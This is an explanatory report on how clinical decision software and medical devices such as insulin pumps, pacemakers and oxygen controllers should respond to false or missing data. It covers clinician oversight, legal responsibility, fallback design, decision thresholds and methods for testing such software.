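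The conditions made the errors easier to catch. The dangerous doses were extreme, the doctors were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system on patients in real time. They had also chosen their own dose before they saw the recommendation, which gave them an independent judgment to compare it with that a doctor who sees the recommendation first doesn't have.

The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If one recommendation in 20 were dangerous, then out of 1,000 they would stop about 42 of the 50 dangerous ones and 276 of the 950 safe ones. That may be worthwhile if the doctor's own dose is also safe. But if the software is usually better than the doctor, patients lose much of its benefit when doctors reject it this often.

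The oxygen protocol at LDS Hospital provides evidence from real care. Faulty input often caused the protocol's incorrect instructions. In the group of patients studied, staff followed nearly all the correct instructions but only 27.3% of the incorrect ones. Three features of that setting probably helped staff catch the errors.

Staff could see or already knew many of the inputs, including changes they had made but not yet charted. This fits a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to check independently.

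The logic was also predictable. The hospital's own physicians and nurses had written the protocol, so someone who knew it could work out roughly what the next instruction should be and notice when it was different. Explanations supplied with the advice do not fully replace this predictability. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that such explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The doctors in the simulated ward paid no more attention to the AI's explanations when its recommendation was dangerous than when it was safe.

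Finally, each instruction made a small change, and staff could wait for the patient to settle and run the protocol again. Heavy workloads reduce this advantage. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* lists cognitive load among the main influences on overreliance, along with task complexity and the effort of verification.

These conditions protect best against late entries and contradictory data. They do little against a sensor reading that is false but plausible, because a clinician who sees the input, understands the rule and has time to think may still find no inconsistency.

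### Who is responsible

Clinicians are often legally expected to catch the error anyway. Prictor analyzes Australian law through an invented case in which a program fails to recognize that a patient's heart drug is partly a beta blocker and recommends adding another beta blocker. The doctor prescribes it, and the patient dies of an overdose.

Prictor concludes that a court would probably hold the doctor in breach of the duty of care. The program is meant to support a decision, and respected practitioners are unlikely to testify that relying on it completely is competent practice. A claim against the developer would be harder because the patient's estate would first have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, which the law already recognizes between doctor and patient.

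ElectronicHealthcare (2003) summarizes a warning by Eta Berner, a professor of healthcare informatics in Alabama, that a hospital could be liable for faulty or incomplete rules even if a vendor programmed them.

In Prictor's analysis, the court would also consider how likely the harm was and how burdensome preventing it would have been. The doctor in the hypothetical case could have checked the medication record. If a glucose sensor had given a false but ordinary-looking reading, the equivalent precaution would be a second measurement, perhaps for every patient and every reading. By the same reasoning, a court might be less likely to blame a clinician who had no specific reason to doubt the sensor.

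## What counts as a safe failure

Clinicians miss some false readings, so a program needs its own response, called a *fallback*, to data that fail its checks or never arrive. A failure is safe if the patient is unlikely to come to serious harm after normal operation stops and before somebody restores proper treatment. A device can shut down, sound an alarm or display an error message and still fail unsafely.

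In July 2025, Tandem Diabetes Care wrote to users of its t:slim X2 insulin pump about a wiring fault in the speaker that sounds the pump's alarms. The pump tests the speaker by measuring the electric current. Tandem says that if the result is outside a set range, the pump signals a malfunction, stops delivering insulin and no longer works. According to MedTech Dive, the malfunction also cuts the pump's link to the user's glucose sensor, so the pump stops showing glucose readings just as glucose is likely to rise. The American College of Physicians' *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) reports 700 adverse events, meaning confirmed high blood glucose or events requiring medical intervention, and 59 injuries. The FDA had no reports of deaths.

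Stopping a pump that can no longer sound an alarm is defensible, since its user might not notice a blocked tube. But many users depend on the pump for all their insulin, and the speaker fault did not stop the pump from delivering it. The t:slim pump's shutdown deprived its user of a treatment, whereas the Verio IQ meter, which also switched itself off, deprived its user of a reading.

An alarm or error message would not have guaranteed safety either, because someone would still have had to notice it and act in time.

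### Five fallbacks

Most fallbacks are one of five kinds, or several of them in sequence. Each can be right for one patient and harmful for another.

| Fallback | Where it is right | Where it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Fall silent | A program that suggests trials without the ventilator has no recent breathing rate, so the patient stays on the machine | An insulin pump stops delivering |
| Hold the last value | An oximeter loses its signal for ten seconds, and a stable patient's oxygen stays where it was | A patient recovers during a long loss of signal but stays on 100% oxygen |
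| Use a preset treatment | A pacemaker picks up interference and paces at a fixed rate | A preterm infant who is short of oxygen gets the smaller amount that suits the infant when well |
| Continue with fewer functions | An insulin pump without sensor readings keeps to the rate its user programmed | The user's glucose falls overnight, and the pump no longer pauses the insulin |
| Hand over to a person | A ventilator calls a nurse who is ten steps away | A defibrillator asks for a decision that the patient needs within seconds |

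"Hold the last value" can mean keeping the last reading and continuing to apply the rules to it, or keeping the last treatment setting and no longer applying the rules. The naive oxygen program kept the reading, and a stored reading of 85 led it to raise the patient's oxygen from 30% to 100%. If it had kept the setting, the oxygen would have stayed at 30%. The prototype tested in *Feasibility and reliability of an automated controller of inspired oxygen concentration* kept the setting when the oximeter's signal-quality index fell below 0.30, holding the oxygen at its last level from before the index dropped.

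Tandem remedied a different fault by having pumps continue with fewer functions. The company's Control-IQ+ software adjusts insulin automatically from sensor readings. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a defect that appeared after the sensor lost its connection for a while. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, the software miscalculated the trend across the gap and could give too much or too little insulin. The recall covered only 63 pumps. Tandem told their owners to turn the software off, after which the pumps delivered insulin at the rates the owners had programmed. The error arose when the software used readings from either side of the gap, so designers have to test the return to normal operation as well as the fallback.

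### When to withhold action

Often the choice is between acting on a doubtful reading and ignoring it. Let *p* be the probability that the reading is false, *A* the harm of acting on a false reading, and *W* the harm of withholding action on a true one. Acting does harm only if the reading is false, so over many such cases its average harm is *pA*. Withholding does harm only if the reading is true, so its average harm is (1 − *p*)*W*. Withholding is better when

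*pA* > (1 − *p*)*W*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*A* + *W*)

Suppose a needless shock from a defibrillator counts as 5 units of harm and a failure to treat real fibrillation counts as 100. These numbers are invented, but only their ratio affects the threshold, which is 100/105, or about 0.95. The device should therefore withhold the shock only if the reading is more than 95% likely to be false.

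In the hypothetical heart-rhythm alarm, 495 of 590 alarms were false, so *p* is about 0.84. If the alarm triggered a shock, shocking would cause an average harm of 0.84 × 5 ≈ 4.2, and withholding the shock would cause an average harm of 0.16 × 100 ≈ 16. The device should therefore shock, even though about five in six shocks would be needless.

For extra insulin, the relative harms are reversed. An overdose given because of a falsely high reading can kill, while high glucose usually takes longer to become dangerous. With *A* = 100 and *W* = 10, the threshold is 10/110, or about 0.09, so a program should withhold the extra insulin on fairly slight suspicion that the reading is false.

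The rule allows only two options, but a device can often wait for more data. Suppose the defibrillator could wait a few seconds and then be certain whether the reading was true, and the delay would do 2 units of harm to a patient in real fibrillation. The average harm of waiting is 2(1 − *p*), so waiting is better than an immediate shock whenever *p* is above 2/7, or about 0.29. At *p* = 0.84, the average harm is about 0.3 units for waiting and 4.2 for an immediate shock. Medtronic's lead alert delays shocks this way by making the defibrillator count more short intervals first. A real delay leaves some uncertainty, so the benefit would be smaller than in this example.

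Harms can also accumulate. One needless shock may count as 5, but a broken lead gave one Minneapolis patient 54 of them. If a fault will produce that many, the total is 270 and the threshold falls to 100/370, or 0.27. The right value of *A* therefore depends on what will happen if the fault continues.

Often nobody knows *p*, especially for a kind of fault that has not occurred before. But an exact value may be unnecessary. With a threshold of 0.95, every estimate between 0.3 and 0.9 leads to the same decision. If *p* could be anything, a designer might compare the worst outcome of each choice, 5 for acting and 100 for withholding, and choose to act. But a device that always followed that policy would keep shocking a patient whose lead was plainly broken.

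A less obvious weakness of the rule is that it treats a false reading as if the patient were well. A detached sensor gives no information about the patient, who may still need treatment. When there is no reading to judge true or false, the designer has to estimate the patient's likely condition from other evidence.

### A pacemaker and a defibrillator

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to a heart that would otherwise beat too slowly, and it holds back a pulse each time it senses one of the heart's own beats. If it mistakes electrical noise for heartbeats, it may hold back pulses that the patient needs, which StatPearls calls potentially life-threatening.

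For a pacemaker, then, acting on the reading means not sending a pulse, and withholding action means sending one. If the harm of failing to pace because of noise is 100 and the harm of pacing a heart that is already beating is 1, the threshold probability of noise is 1/101, or about 0.01, so the device should disregard its readings at the first sign of noise. Many pacemakers do roughly this. If signals keep arriving faster than any heart could beat, for example seven times a second, the device treats them as interference and paces at a fixed rate until they stop. Doctors can also choose fixed-rate pacing in advance. Boston Scientific provides a setting for operations that use electrocautery, which cuts or seals tissue with electric current.

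Fixed-rate pacing can harm some patients, because a pulse that arrives at the wrong moment after a natural beat can occasionally set off a dangerous rhythm. Boston Scientific advises against it in patients whose own heartbeats are likely to compete with the pulses. A pacemaker in this mode can also fail to deliver pulses. *An Unexpected Pacemaker Response to Catheter Ablation* (Alkukhun, Jessel and colleagues, 2023) describes one that did so during a heart procedure. Still, for most patients a few unneeded pulses do far less harm than a long pause.

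A defibrillator has no comparable default. It can't sensibly shock at regular intervals, and if it never shocks, fibrillation goes untreated. The designer can tell from the threshold which mistake to prefer, but no setting avoids both. Much of the work on defibrillators therefore goes into recognizing noise, whereas a pacemaker can often tolerate mistakes about it.

### An insulin pump without its sensor

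The Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump that sticks to the skin. In automated mode, it uses readings from a separate sensor to predict the user's glucose an hour ahead and adjusts the insulin every five minutes. The pump and sensor can lose contact if the user's body blocks the radio signal between them.

After 20 minutes without readings, the pump enters a state called "Limited", in which it stops adjusting the insulin rate in response to glucose. According to the Omnipod user guide, every five minutes it compares the rate the user has programmed for that time of day with its own estimate from the user's recent insulin needs, and delivers the lower one. If the programmed rate is 0.60 units an hour and the estimate is 0.48, the pump gives 0.04 units every five minutes.

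A different rule applies if the pump had already paused the insulin because glucose was low or falling.

| Time without readings | Insulin | What the user is told |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | still paused | no alarm for missing readings |
| 20 to 60 minutes | still paused | the app shows "Limited" |
| After 60 minutes | restarts at the lower of the two rates | an alarm, repeated every 15 minutes until the user acknowledges it, then every hour until readings return |

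The pump thus stops insulin for up to an hour, then continues with fewer functions, and alerts a person at about the time insulin restarts. The one-hour limit is a compromise, since a longer pause could let glucose climb until acids build up in the blood, which can be fatal. But if the user's glucose was 58 and falling when the signal stopped and she sleeps through the alarm, the pump resumes insulin without any evidence that she has recovered. Choosing the lower rate reduces this danger but does not remove it.

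The pump also checks for some false readings. If it has paused insulin for a long time, or delivered the most it is allowed to, and glucose has hardly responded, an alarm prompts the user to test with a separate meter. The pump then stops adjusting insulin and, in newer versions, stays in the Limited state until the user acknowledges the alarm. If a sensor is stuck at 260, extra insulin does not bring the reading down, and the lack of response triggers the alarm, but the user will already have received the insulin. The same alarm can occur when the sensor is right and the insulin is leaking onto the skin, so the pump can't determine which remedy the user needs.

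### Oxygen for preterm infants

*Oxidant Stress, Hyperoxia/Hypoxia and Neonatal Respiratory Disorders* reports that automated oxygen controllers keep preterm infants in the target range for longer than manual control does, and reduce the time spent both above and below it. The controllers' long-term benefit is still uncertain, according to *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring*.

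Langanky, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *Pulse oximetry signal loss during hypoxic episodes in preterm infants*, examined what one such controller, SPOC, does when the oximeter's signal becomes unreliable. SPOC immediately switches to a preset oxygen level. In the study, this backup level followed the infant's average over the previous 15 minutes, which the software updated every five minutes. When the signal returned, the controller resumed adjusting the oxygen.

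Suppose an infant usually needs 30% oxygen. Her saturation drops, and the controller raises the oxygen to 45%. Then the signal fails, and the oxygen falls back to about 30%. That level suited her when she was well, but she now needs more.

The team recorded 24 infants for a median of 12.7 hours each and found 76 episodes in which saturation stayed below 80% for at least 30 seconds. The signal failed during 50 of these episodes (66%), typically for a total of 51 seconds. It was missing for about 40% of the time in those 50 episodes, but for only 1% to 5% of the time over whole recordings. A designer who assumed that signal loss was random would badly underestimate how often the fallback is in use while an infant's saturation is low.

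Median saturation was 82% both before and after the losses. Of 102 losses, 90 ended with the infant still below the target range, 11 within it and one above. Under the withholding rule, lowering the oxygen was therefore better only if a spell of unneeded oxygen does more than 7.5 times (90/12) as much harm as a spell of continued shortage. That ratio probably overstates the case against the fallback, because some infants might have recovered during the loss if their oxygen had stayed high.

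Episodes with signal loss lasted a median of 135 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for those without. Langanky and colleagues suggest that the fallback may prolong episodes, but a longer episode also gives the signal more time to fail. They propose keeping the raised oxygen level during a loss, or even increasing it slightly. Lim and colleagues had earlier advised against blind adjustments, partly because saturation tended to be about 3 points higher when the signal returned. Langanky and colleagues' study was small, took place at one hospital and did not test their proposal, so they rightly ask for a trial before anyone changes the software.

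### SmartCare on a ventilator

SmartCare/PS is a rule-based program that reduces a patient's dependence on a ventilator. It resembles the Ventilator Manager (VM), except that it changes the machine's settings itself. It controls pressure support, the push that the ventilator adds to each breath the patient starts. Every two or five minutes, the program classifies the patient's breathing into one of eight diagnoses, such as "hypoventilation", and then adjusts the support. It bases the diagnosis on the breathing rate, the volume of each breath and the carbon dioxide breathed out.

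Dräger's *Instructions for Use SmartCare/PS* (2010) is unusually explicit about which patients the system is designed for. They must weigh between 15 and 200 kilograms, breathe spontaneously, and have a stable circulation and enough oxygen. The manual calls for close monitoring if severe lung disease or a neurological disorder affects a patient's control of breathing, because the rules depend on this control working.

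SmartCare's response to lost data depends on why the data were lost. It waits while staff suction the airway or calibrate the carbon dioxide sensor, but interrupts the session if they switch off carbon dioxide or airflow monitoring. The ventilator continues with the last values SmartCare set, and staff can change the pressure support at any time.

Holding the last setting is reasonable here. If the support is higher than the patient needs, the main harm is that the patient comes off the ventilator more slowly. If SmartCare had just lowered the support and the patient is now tiring, other safeguards should respond. Dräger recommends alarms for a breathing rate above 40 breaths per minute in patients of 36 kilograms or more, and for a 25% change in the volume breathed per minute. It also recommends a pulse oximeter. SmartCare does not use the oximeter's readings to classify breathing, so a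 fault in SmartCare's own sensors need not affect them. If the patient stops breathing, a backup mode delivers breaths at a volume and rate that staff have chosen, and SmartCare will not start unless this mode is on.

Losing airflow monitoring is more worrying than losing carbon dioxide readings, because the alarm for the volume breathed presumably depends on the same measurement. Even then, intensive care patients have staff nearby. The same fallback would be much less safe in a ventilator at home.

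### Whether every system has a safe state

A safe state is a condition a system can enter that does no harm, whatever has gone wrong. An elevator can stop and a train can brake, but an insulin pump has no safe state because either stopping or continuing can injure its user. A defibrillator has none either. Engineers sometimes wrongly assume that every system has one.

A more modest claim is that a device can always switch to a simple treatment that keeps the patient alive. Boston Scientific designed its pacemakers to do this. After three system resets within 48 hours, the device enters "Safety Mode", which paces at 72.5 beats a minute with settings that doctors cannot change. In some of the company's Accolade family of pacemakers, the battery developed a high internal resistance, so its voltage dipped when the pacemaker communicated by radio. Repeated dips caused the resets.

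In Safety Mode the pacemaker is very sensitive to small signals and measures them between the heart and its own case, across the chest muscles. It can therefore mistake muscle activity for heartbeats and withhold its pulses. The mode includes fixed-rate pacing in response to noise, but muscle signals are presumably too irregular to trigger it every time. The fallback can thus be more vulnerable to false readings than normal operation. Hauser, Kapphahn-Bergs and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients*, report that in 2023 the company acknowledged, for an earlier family of devices, pauses of about 20 seconds and three deaths among patients who depended on their pacemakers.

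Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) for the Accolade pacemaker family cites a study in which 52% of at-risk patients whose pacemakers entered Safety Mode had major complications, including fainting, falls and death. By March 18, 2026, the company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem, according to FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*. The most common outcome is early replacement of the device, so many of those injuries may be replacement operations.

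Safety Mode is still better than a pacemaker that stops, and it may do little harm to a patient whose own heartbeat is adequate. But the battery overload came from radio communication, which the pacemaker could do without for a while. In August 2025 the company released software that tests the battery daily and turns off wireless communication when the resistance gets too high, leaving pacing unchanged. This fallback was gentler than Safety Mode, but a nearby magnet could produce a false result and turn off the wireless link, and with it the remote monitoring that would have warned the clinic of trouble. An update in March 2026 corrected this. FDA cautions that one of the battery warnings may still be oversensitive, which could lead surgeons to remove pacemakers too early.

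Many systems do have a state that is safe for a particular patient for a limited time. Funke (2006), in *Methods and apparatus for controlling a pacing system*, a Medtronic patent, applies part of this idea by adjusting the response to interference according to how much the patient depends on the pacemaker. The time limit matters as much as the patient. A ventilator that holds its last setting needs a nurse within minutes, while an insulin pump on a fixed rate may be safe for some hours. A patient with no heartbeat of her own may lose consciousness during a 20-second pause in pacing, before anyone can respond to an alarm.

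## How to test software outside its normal range

Fallback code runs only when something has gone wrong, so tests with ordinary data never reach it. Testers have to simulate faults such as a lost signal or an impossible number, and decide beforehand what the program should do in each case.

*Verification* is checking that a program follows its specification, and *validation* is checking that what it does is right for patients. A program for the invented oxygen rule passes verification if it adds ten percentage points at a saturation of 87% and none at 88%. It would still fail validation in a preterm infant, for whom ten points may be far too much. The count of incorrect instructions at LDS Hospital was a form of verification, because the researchers compared each instruction with the paper protocol rather than the patient's needs.

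Specifications often don't define what software should do with inputs outside its normal range. The oxygen rule doesn't cover a reading of 127, for example, so a tester can't say whether doing nothing is correct. Someone first has to specify the correct response, which is as much a medical decision as a technical one.

### What the MYCIN evaluation tested

The MYCIN team tried to validate its program three times. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the team's own account, describes two early studies in which specialists approved about 75% of the program's advice on blood infections. The team had wanted 90% approval before doctors used MYCIN on patients. But the specialists knew they were judging a computer, and nobody had measured how often specialists approve of each other's advice.

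In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended drugs from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

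| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases approved by a majority of the raters (five or more of the eight), out of 10 | Cases with a treatable microbe left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
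| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

This is good evidence that MYCIN, given an accurate summary, chose drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists did. Its score of 65% looks low only because the raters disagreed so much. A later analysis in *The Problem of Evaluation* estimates that two such experts would disagree about a prescription 4 times in 10.

The study could not show how MYCIN handled false data, because MYCIN, the Stanford doctors and the raters all worked from the same summaries. If a summary had contained a wrong laboratory result, MYCIN and the doctors might have made the same mistake, and the raters might have approved it.

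Yu and colleagues gave missing data a little more attention. In six of the ten cases, microscopy had found no organisms in the spinal fluid, so the prescribers had to choose drugs without that evidence. They also point out that in one case MYCIN would have treated the right infection even if the doctor had overlooked the patient's purpura, a purplish rash, which amounts to a test of one missing finding in one patient.

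Clancey and Cooper varied the certainty factors in MYCIN's rules over a wide range and found that its decisions hardly changed, so its advice didn't depend on the factors' exact values. They didn't vary the patients' data, however. Changing one finding at a time would have shown which laboratory errors were most likely to change the treatment.

### Checking the rules without running them

Some faults can be found by examining the rules themselves. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a checker for ONCOCIN, the cancer-treatment program. The checker gathers all the rules that set the same value in the same context, lists every combination of their conditions, and finds which rules apply to each. Two rules that apply to the same situation *conflict* if they give different results and are *redundant*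 if they give the same result. One rule *subsumes* another if the other is identical except for extra conditions. If no rule applies to a combination, the checker reports that one may be missing.

One published example covers the rules for dosing cyclophosphamide, a chemotherapy drug, after a programmer had added one rule and deleted another. Three conditions with two possible values each give 2³ = 8 combinations.

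| Blood counts allow full dose | Treatment cycle | Cycles since major radiation | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | first | 1 | one, plus a default |
| yes | first | other | default only |
| yes | later | 1 | one, plus a default |
| yes | later | other | default only |
| no | first | 1 | two, same dose (redundant) |
| no | first | other | none |
| no | later | 1 | two, different doses (conflict) |
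| no | later | other | none |

Every problem is in the lower half of the table, among patients whose blood counts called for a smaller dose. In the conflict, only one of the two rules reduced the dose for low counts. ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that succeeded, so the patient's dose would have depended on which rule it tried first.

Suwa and colleagues report that the checker found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. They warn that a program may still contain errors after hundreds of test runs, which is a good reason to check the rules directly as well. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes another checker that also finds circular chains of rules that depend on each other's conclusions.

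The ONCOCIN checker did not account for unknown or uncertain values. Its table has rows for "yes" and "no" but none for "unknown". Allowing "unknown" for each of the three conditions would give 3³ = 27 combinations, and the checker would miss 19 of them. It also cannot detect a false blood count, because a false count leads to the wrong row of a correct table.

A check for missing rules also can't find a gap that a default has filled with the wrong answer. In another printed example, for the drug dacarbazine, one rule gives 25% of the dose when the white cell count is at least 1,500 but below 2,000, another gives 50% in the next range up, and the default is 100%. By these rules alone, a patient with a dangerously low count of 1,000 would get the full dose, yet the checker reported no problems. Another part of ONCOCIN may well have stopped treatment at such counts.

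Testers can plant errors in software to measure how many their tests catch. *Validating the Knowledge Base of a Therapy Planning System* describes how planted errors were used to find the limits of ScriptGen, a program that generated test cases for ONCOCIN. Suppose testers plant 20 errors, and their tests find 15 of them along with 6 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the tests catch about 75% of them, so there were about 8 real errors and about 2 remain. The estimate is too optimistic if testers plant only the kinds of error they already know to look for.

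### A test table for the oxygen rule

*Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes writing tests as tables before building an alert, so that nurses and doctors could review what the alert was supposed to do. The same approach suits the invented oxygen rule. In the table below, "hold" means leaving the oxygen setting unchanged, which is only one possible fallback.

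| Test | Saturation reading | Oxygen setting | Required result | Naive program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 87 | 40% | raise to 50% | raises to 50% |
| At the threshold | 88 | 40% | no change | no change |
| Last setting with room for ten points | 87 | 90% | raise to 100% | raises to 100% |
| Just past that setting | 87 | 91% | raise to 100% | requests 101% |
| Highest real saturation | 100 | 40% | no change | no change |
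| Just past that saturation | 101 | 40% | hold and alert | no change, no alert |
| Code for "no reading" | 127 | 40% | hold and alert | no change, no alert |
| Zero in an empty field | 0 | 40% | hold and alert | raises to 50% |
| Reading ten minutes old | 85 | 40% | hold and alert | raises to 50% |
| Patient really at 84% | 84 | 40% | raise to 50% | raises to 50% |
| Patient really at 97% | 84 | 40% | no change | raises to 50% |

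The naive program passes five of the eleven tests, and those five are the ones a hurried developer would be most likely to write.

Tests at a boundary are far more useful than tests chosen at random. If a programmer mistakenly writes "88 or below" instead of "below 88", only a reading of 88 exposes the mistake. A whole number picked at random from 0 to 100 has a 1 in 101 chance of being 88.

Some boundaries come from the equipment and don't appear in any medical rule. The Verio glucose meters had a stated limit of 600 but failed at 1,024, so tests at 599, 600 and 601 could all have passed. Testers therefore need to know how each device stores and sends its numbers.

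The last two rows have the same input but require different results, so no program that receives only these numbers can pass both tests.

### Damaging the data on purpose

In *fault injection*, testers deliberately corrupt good data. They might replay a patient's recorded oxygen saturation readings with some deleted, others delayed by ten minutes, one value repeated for an hour or the unit changed. They then compare the program's output with its output for the original recording. Because they know what they changed, they know which readings the program should have rejected.

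Where testers introduce a fault determines which parts of the system they test. Writing a zero into the program's memory tests the rule but skips the code that converts the oximeter's output into a number. Pulling the clip off someone's finger tests the whole path from sensor to rule, but it takes longer and is harder to repeat exactly.

What a test finds also depends on when the signal is lost and restored. Tandem's insulin software went wrong after its sensor reconnected, so a test that ended while the signal was still missing would have missed the fault. Deleting readings at random can also make a test too easy. In the preterm infants whom Langanky and colleagues studied, the oximeter lost its signal far more often while oxygen was low than at other times, so a realistic test of an oxygen controller would remove the signal just as the infant's saturation falls.

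The number of tests grows quickly when faults are combined. A program with six inputs and five kinds of fault needs 30 tests to try each fault alone, and another 375 to try every pair of faults on two different inputs (15 pairs of inputs × 25 combinations of faults). Testers who can't run them all might begin with faults that share a cause, such as losing both the saturation and pulse readings when one clip slips.

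Fault injection covers only the faults that testers think of. A tester who didn't know that maltose could affect a glucose strip's reading would have had no reason to add it to a blood sample.

### Adding recorded noise to a clean signal

Made-up faults are often tidier than real ones. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database* offers ECGs with real noise. To record the noise, researchers placed electrodes on the limbs of physically active volunteers, in positions where the heart's signal didn't show. They captured slow drift of the baseline, electrical activity from muscles, and disturbance from moving electrodes. PhysioNet describes electrode movement as generally the most troublesome because it can look like extra heartbeats and simple filters can't easily remove it.

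The researchers added the electrode noise to two clean ECGs at six strengths, making 12 half-hour recordings. Each recording starts with five clean minutes, then alternates two noisy minutes with two clean ones. The signal has about 250 times the power of the noise at the mildest strength (24 decibels) and about a quarter of the noise's power at the worst (−6 decibels).

A person may be unable to read the worst tracings, but testers still know where every heartbeat is because the labels come from the clean originals. If the clean ECG has 150 beats in a two-minute stretch and a program reports 210, at least 60 of them are false. Running the program at all six strengths also shows whether its errors increase gradually or jump. A jump with no warning from the program is what this report calls brittleness, and this test is one of the few ways to measure it directly. Testers can also use the clean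 stretches in between to check whether the program recovers.

But twelve recordings made from two ECGs can't represent the variety of human hearts. Added noise also leaves the heart's signal intact underneath, whereas an electrode that falls off removes it. And since the recordings are public, a developer can tune a program to do well on them without making it better at handling other noise.

### How many tests are enough

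A program that passes every test may still fail sometimes. If it fails with probability *p* in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

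*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Independent tests, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (3/*n* is too rough here and gives 30%) |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The drugs MYCIN recommended covered every treatable microbe in ten cases. If those cases had been a random sample, this result would have been compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

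Even a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 decisions is not especially strict for a program that runs every minute. The oxygen program makes 1,440 decisions a day for each patient, so at that rate it would fail about once every 69 days at one bed, or every three or four days on a ward with 20. If the program failed once during testing, the bound would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and the testers would need about 474,000 tests to support the same claim.

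A hospital could easily collect 300,000 minute-by-minute readings, for example 3,000 from each of 100 patients, but they would not be independent tests. A loose clip stays loose from one minute to the next, and nail polish that interferes with the sensor's light does so all day. If failures depended entirely on the patient, 3,000 readings from one person would provide no more evidence than one. The hospital would then have only 100 independent tests, and the bound would be 3% instead of 0.001%.

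The truth usually lies in between. Statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *m* is the number of readings per patient and *r* is the correlation between failures in the same patient, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With *r* = 0.1, the 300,000 readings are worth about 1,000 independent tests, and the bound is 0.3%. That is 300 times weaker than the simple calculation suggests. Testing more patients helps much more than recording the same patients for longer.

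Backup sensors have the same weakness, as in the earlier vote on the oxygen setting. If two sensors each give a false reading once in 1,000 times and their errors are independent, both are wrong at the same time once in a million. If one error in ten has a shared cause, both are wrong about once in 10,000.

Fault injection can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a cable fault corrupts one reading in 1,000 and the program is otherwise reliable. If it handles 300 different injected cable faults correctly, the bound on its failure rate when a fault occurs is 1%, and the overall bound is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. That takes 300 tests instead of 300,000. The calculation requires a good estimate of how often the fault occurs. The 300 faults must also be as varied as real ones, because repeating a fault adds no evidence if the program always gives the same answer to the same input.

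### Silent running and alert counts

A hospital can also run a program on live data without showing anyone its output. Basit and colleagues did this at a Dallas hospital with an alert for emergency nurses. The alert was meant to appear when a nurse scanned an oral medicine for a patient with a suspected stroke who had not yet had a swallowing test. Such patients may inhale what they try to swallow.

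The test tables had already revealed that the alert stayed off for 2 hours, instead of 24, after a nurse recorded that a patient could take medicines by mouth. The team corrected this and the alert passed its tests. When it then ran silently, it appeared too seldom because the rule covered only scheduled medicines, and the emergency department often ordered them "as needed". The alert had passed verification but failed validation because the specification also omitted as-needed orders, so the tests did not check for them.

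After fixing the rule, the team ran the alert silently for about another 24 hours before showing it to nurses. A day is long enough to catch a common fault, but a fault that occurs once a month on average has only about a 3% chance of appearing in that time. Silent running is also less informative for a closed loop. If the program would have raised the oxygen and the nurse didn't, the later readings show how the patient responded to the nurse's decision, not the program's.

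After release, a hospital can track how often each alert appears, as Wright and colleagues did when they found one that had stopped. If an alert normally appears about 100 times a day, chance would rarely move the count by more than 30, so a fall to 60 would stand out. Rare alerts take longer to judge. If a working alert appears once a week on average, there is still a 5% chance that it won't appear for three weeks, by the same calculation as the 3/*n* bound.

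Counting alerts works best for detecting sudden changes. The number of amiodarone alerts fell slowly, so comparing each day's count with the previous day's might not have revealed the problem. The count also stays the same if a program misses ten correct alerts it used to give and adds ten false ones.

Repeating old tests can catch some of these faults sooner. The MYCIN team recommended keeping a library of past cases and rerunning them after every change, in case a new rule spoiled previously good advice. Basit and colleagues automated this kind of testing for their hospital's live record system, where 6,126 checks ran in under three minutes. Some checks compared important look-up tables with the expected contents. A similar check on amiodarone's internal code would have exposed the fault as soon as the code changed, more than three years before anyone discovered it.

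### What regulators ask for

In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, FDA gives the example of a ventilator that adjusts inspired oxygen in response to a pulse oximeter. The invented oxygen rule would also fit if the program changed the setting itself. The guidance covers testing in animals, testing in simulation alone, and *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, in which the real device treats a simulated patient. The last method suits fault injection because testers can disconnect a sensor at the worst possible moment without endangering anyone. The recommendations aren't binding, and manufacturers can use other methods.

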